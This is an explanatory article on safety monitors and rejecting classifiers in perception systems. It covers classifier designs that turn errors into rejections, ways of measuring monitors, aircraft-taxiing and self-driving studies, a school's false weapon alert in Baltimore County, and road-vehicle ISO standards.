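Whether 19,900 false rejections are acceptable depends on which errors the monitors catch. If the car slows down after each rejection, the false rejections cost about 20,000 in total, using the costs from the bag example. Catching the 800 errors saves about 400,000 if half are pedestrians labelled as bags and the rest are bags labelled as pedestrians. If only one in 100 is a missed pedestrian, the saving is about 15,000, and the monitors do more harm than good.

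A false rejection rate of 1% would also make a car unusable if the car braked at every rejection. With a camera that records 10 frames a second, the monitor would wrongly reject an average of one frame every ten seconds, or 2,880 in eight hours.

If the car responded only when the monitor rejected at least three of five successive frames, and false rejections were independent, they would trigger a response in only about three of the day's five-frame windows. The real number would be higher because one patch of glare can cause dozens of false rejections in a row.

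### Nine ways to build a classifier that can reject

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), describe nine designs that turn errors into rejections. Five of them add a check to a single classifier:

- A self-checking classifier has its own built-in measure of trust.
- A watchdog timer rejects an output if the classifier took unusually long or short to produce it.
- An input processor checks the input.
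- An output processor rejects labels with low confidence.
- A safety wrapper combines several checks. In the experiments, it rejects a label if either the input check or the output check fails.

The other four combine several classifiers, each of which can reject an input. Recovery blocks run them in sequence until one gives a label. Voting and weighted voting run them in parallel, and stacking trains a further classifier to make the final decision from their outputs.

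The experiments leave out the watchdog timer, whose results depend on the hardware, and the self-checking classifier, because common learning algorithms have no suitable built-in measure. The abstract's claim that the experiments cover all nine designs is therefore incorrect.

Khokhar and colleagues tested the rest on three datasets of measurements and three of photographs. The test inputs included unfamiliar ones, such as types of network attack missing from the training data, and photographs with added noise or other alterations. The output check rejected any label with a confidence below 0.8.

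The table shows some of the best and worst measured results. Errors and rejections are shares of all inputs, and selective risk is calculated from the published rates.

| Design, classifier and data | Errors before | Errors after | Rejected | Rejections that were errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check, random forest, metro train faults | 12.6% | under 0.1% | 12.6% | 99.6% | under 0.1% |
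| Safety wrapper, random forest, network attacks | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 43.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety wrapper, logistic regression, network attacks | 24.5% | 1.1% | 76.1% | 30.7% | 4.6% |
| Output check, decision tree, network attacks | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0% | – | 12.3% |

In the first result, the check rejected almost all of the errors and almost no correct classifications. About 12% of the test inputs in that collection came from an unfamiliar type of fault, and these inputs probably account for most of the errors and rejections.

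The wrapper around logistic regression left the fewest errors on network attacks, but only because it rejected three quarters of all inputs. The labels it did not reject were less reliable than those of the wrapped random forest, which rejected far fewer inputs. The output check had no effect on the decision tree, because the tree's confidence is always 1.

On photographs of facial expressions, the best wrappers caught almost 90% of errors. On flowers, only about 30% to 40% of the labels that output checks and wrappers rejected were wrong. Input checks rejected few photographs and caught few errors. The results on photographs therefore don't support the abstract's recommendation to use input checks in systems that can tolerate more rejections.

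### Choosing checks that fail differently

For designs with several classifiers, Khokhar and colleagues propose choosing members by how their failures overlap. They measure how often two members give different outputs, how often both are wrong (double fault) and how often both reject (double reject). A good combination has few double faults, because no later stage can correct an error that every member accepts.

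Their figures show that this is difficult. One member combined a decision tree with an input check, and another combined a random forest with a different input check. Averaged over the three datasets, the first let through errors on 1.6% of inputs, the second on 2.7%, and both on about 1%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 0.04%. A random forest consists of many decision trees, which is probably why the two classifiers often misclassified the same inputs.

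In recovery blocks, the first member should make few errors, even if it rejects many inputs, and the last should reject few. If the first member rarely rejects, the later ones rarely run, and its errors go uncorrected. Aldomà and colleagues' cascade for traffic signs works similarly.

In the measurements, voting left few errors but also lost correct labels. Recovery blocks kept about as many correct labels as an ordinary random forest but caught fewer errors than voting. Stacking was the only design that increased the number of correct labels. The tasks had two classes, normal and anomalous, and its final classifier learned that an input the other classifiers rejected was probably anomalous.

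This helps only when rejected inputs tend to belong to one class. In a car that distinguishes ten object classes, it would not identify the class of a rejected object. It could also cause false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs.

### Safety gained, hazard remaining, availability lost

The comparison of the nine designs counts every error and every rejection equally. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that depend on the consequences for the whole system. The developer defines one score for safety and another for progress on the task, such as the distance a car has driven. Averaged over the test inputs,

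safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor

availability cost = progress without the monitor − progress with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard without the monitor. In the simplest version, the safety score is 0 for an error that the monitor misses and 1 otherwise, and the progress score is 0 for a false rejection and 1 otherwise. The two independent monitors above would then have a safety gain of 0.0008, a residual hazard of 0.0002 and an availability cost of about 0.02.

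Guerin and colleagues compared this simple version with one based on accidents. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The car stopped if its detector found a person in the danger area or a monitor reported a problem. The monitor checked each image's contrast and whether detections were consistent from frame to frame. The experimenters ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and rain.

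| Method of scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Scored by image, the monitor caught about three quarters of the detection errors and caused few false alarms, but it prevented only half of the accidents. Without it, the car hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs, or about eight of the 53. The monitor also reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

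The availability cost is so high because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Each run had 220 frames, so a monitor could judge nearly all of them correctly and still end the drive with one false alarm. A real car could continue after a short stop, which would lower the availability cost. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so the safety gain may be overestimated.

A false rejection can be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for drones making emergency landings in cities. The drone's network picks possible landing areas from an aerial image, and the monitor re-examines them at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

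The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the experimenters scored how well it rejected unsafe areas, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone would land. Sometimes the monitor rejected a good area and left the drone with a worse option, so a threshold that rejects more areas is not always safer.

### Perception errors and system failures

Not every perception error causes an accident, but even a small one can. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) studied this with a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network used images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple controller used these estimates to steer.

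The experimenters calculated whether the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds from each of a grid of starting positions and headings. They then compared these failures with the network's errors. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some starting points where the network's estimates were poor, while the controller steered it off the runway from others where the errors were small. Changing the threshold for a large error did not remove this mismatch.

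An ensemble of five networks had a similar problem. The networks disagreed near the middle of the range of positions and headings, where the aircraft was safe. In some other states they agreed on a wrong estimate, so the ensemble gave no warning. Gupta and colleagues show this on a map of the aircraft's states but give no detection rate for the ensemble, so the result is hard to compare with the high recall that Grewal and colleagues found for driving.

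Gupta and colleagues instead labelled 240,000 images by whether the aircraft would later leave the runway, and trained a network to predict this from a single image. At a new time of day and at two new airports, the network detected between 90% and 97% of the dangerous images. It had more trouble with states close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and with yellow runway lines, which were missing from its training images.

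The fallback slowed the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each image the detector flagged. In one test case, the share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway fell by only 29%, from 25.75% to 18.24%, although the detector recognised about 92% of dangerous images at that airport.

A likely reason is that the fallback was too gentle. The system processed 25 images a second, so continuous warnings would slow the aircraft by 0.25 metres per second each second. It would take 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop from its taxiing speed of 5 metres per second. In eight seconds it would travel 32 metres, compared with 40 without the fallback. A more accurate detector would help little if the aircraft could not stop in time.

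The opposite case, in which perception fails but the system avoids an accident, occurred in a study published in *Nature* in September 2026. Researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, led by Eoin Kenny, developed CW-Net, a module inside a car's planning network. It translates the network's internal values into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and makes the last part of the planner use these concepts to choose a path, so the explanation reflects what the planner used.

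On a private track, Motional's test car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had detected the cyclist. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, CW-Net showed that the developers had not properly configured the planner to detect the cyclist. The planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it got too close.

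The backup worked because it did not rely on the planner's choice of path. But it also concealed the fault, since the car's behaviour looked the same as if the planner had worked. Developers therefore need to record whether an accident happened and, if not, which stage prevented it. If the emergency brakes regularly compensate for the planner, the car has only one working layer in those situations. This example doesn't show how reliable the backup is, because MIT News gives no success rate.

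### Slowing down, stopping or asking a person

Slowing down is often the best first response because it gives the system time to collect more evidence and shortens the car's stopping distance. A car that stops in 14 metres from 50 km/h needs only about 5 metres from 30 km/h. If the next frames show only a bag, the car can speed up again. The taxiing experiment shows that the car has to slow down quickly enough to make a difference.

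A complete stop is safer when the object may be directly ahead, but it can create new hazards. A car behind may be too close to stop in time, and a stationary car can block an ambulance. The car also has to move again at some point. If an unfamiliar object stays in front of it, the input check may keep rejecting the image, and a person or another system has to decide whether to continue.

Railways already have a procedure for missing outputs. Khokhar and colleagues explain that railway components exchange messages at regular intervals, and that the system treats a component as faulty if it sends nothing for several intervals. A classifier's rejection can be handled as a missing message, so a single rejection has little effect, but several in a row put the train into a safe state.

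Sometimes the system can get the missing information from another source. If a car can't read a speed-limit sign, it might use a map to look up the limit at its location. The map may be out of date, but dirt on the sign doesn't affect it.

A person can recognise objects that the software can't, but needs time to understand the situation. If a driver takes five seconds to respond, a car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres before the driver acts. The car should therefore start to slow down when it requests help. In Tempe, the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision, so a handover that began only then would not have helped.

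The driver also has to understand what the car can and can't do. Motional's safety driver had seen the car stop for the cyclist and reasonably concluded that the planner worked. With the explanation from CW-Net, the driver could slow down or take over earlier in similar situations. MIT News reports that, in a larger online study, the explanations also helped people without special training predict a car's behaviour. The study didn't test whether drivers would intervene in time.

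### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Omnilert's weapon detector, which flagged a student's crisps bag in October 2025, used people as its fallback. The system shows each alert to reviewers, who can cancel it, and doesn't send police by itself. The timeline comes from the school system's statement, printed in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*.

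| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The detector sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

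The reviewers corrected the classifier's error but didn't prevent the armed response. The student, Taki Allen, told The Banner that police pointed their guns at him, ordered him to the ground and searched him. They found only the crisps bag.

The review failed to protect him because the alert reached the police another way. Other administrators receive the system's alerts and cancellations, but only for their information. The principal didn't know the reviewers had cancelled this alert, so she made a call that restarted the response.

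A member of the county police department also had this information, having helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The published timeline doesn't show that anyone checked with the reviewers before sending officers to the school.

The school system could send alerts to other administrators only after the review, but alerts about real guns would then arrive a minute or two later. It could also require the school's police officer to confirm an alert's status with the reviewers before calling the precinct. The second change would have stopped this response without delaying the first warning.

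Stevens reports in the newspaper *AFRO* that the school system chose to retrain its staff. Retraining may help people notice a cancellation, but it doesn't by itself close the second route. According to The Banner, county councilman Julian Jones, a former fire chief, had called for a review of the procedures and spoke of "multiple failure points".

Reviewers also have limited time and attention, so they can't make up for a classifier with many false alarms. The detector analyses video from more than 7,000 cameras, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. If each camera produced one false alert a year, a rate invented for illustration, reviewers would have about 19 a day. After hundreds of false alerts, a reviewer may cancel a real one too quickly.

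### What the road-vehicle standards require

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to these measures in cars. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and to reduce the risk. They can improve the system, restrict where and when it operates, or have it hand control to the driver.

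ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Tests of known hazards, such as fog, must show that the measures work. The developer must also search for unknown hazards, for example by driving in varied conditions, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, the manufacturer must watch for new hazards. Records of rejections can help because they identify scenes that the system handles badly.

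ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 as a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers following it derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, then choose a design that meets them, which can include redundant components and monitors. It also covers training data, testing, monitoring in service and the argument that the result is safe enough.

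Neither document prescribes an autoencoder, an ensemble or a particular detection rate. A developer who relies on monitors A and B would have to justify the claim that only 200 errors remain with evidence of how many errors both monitors catch. The developer would also need evidence that the fallback brings the car to a safe state in time. Both documents cover only road vehicles, so a school that buys a weapon detector can't rely on them for its review procedure.
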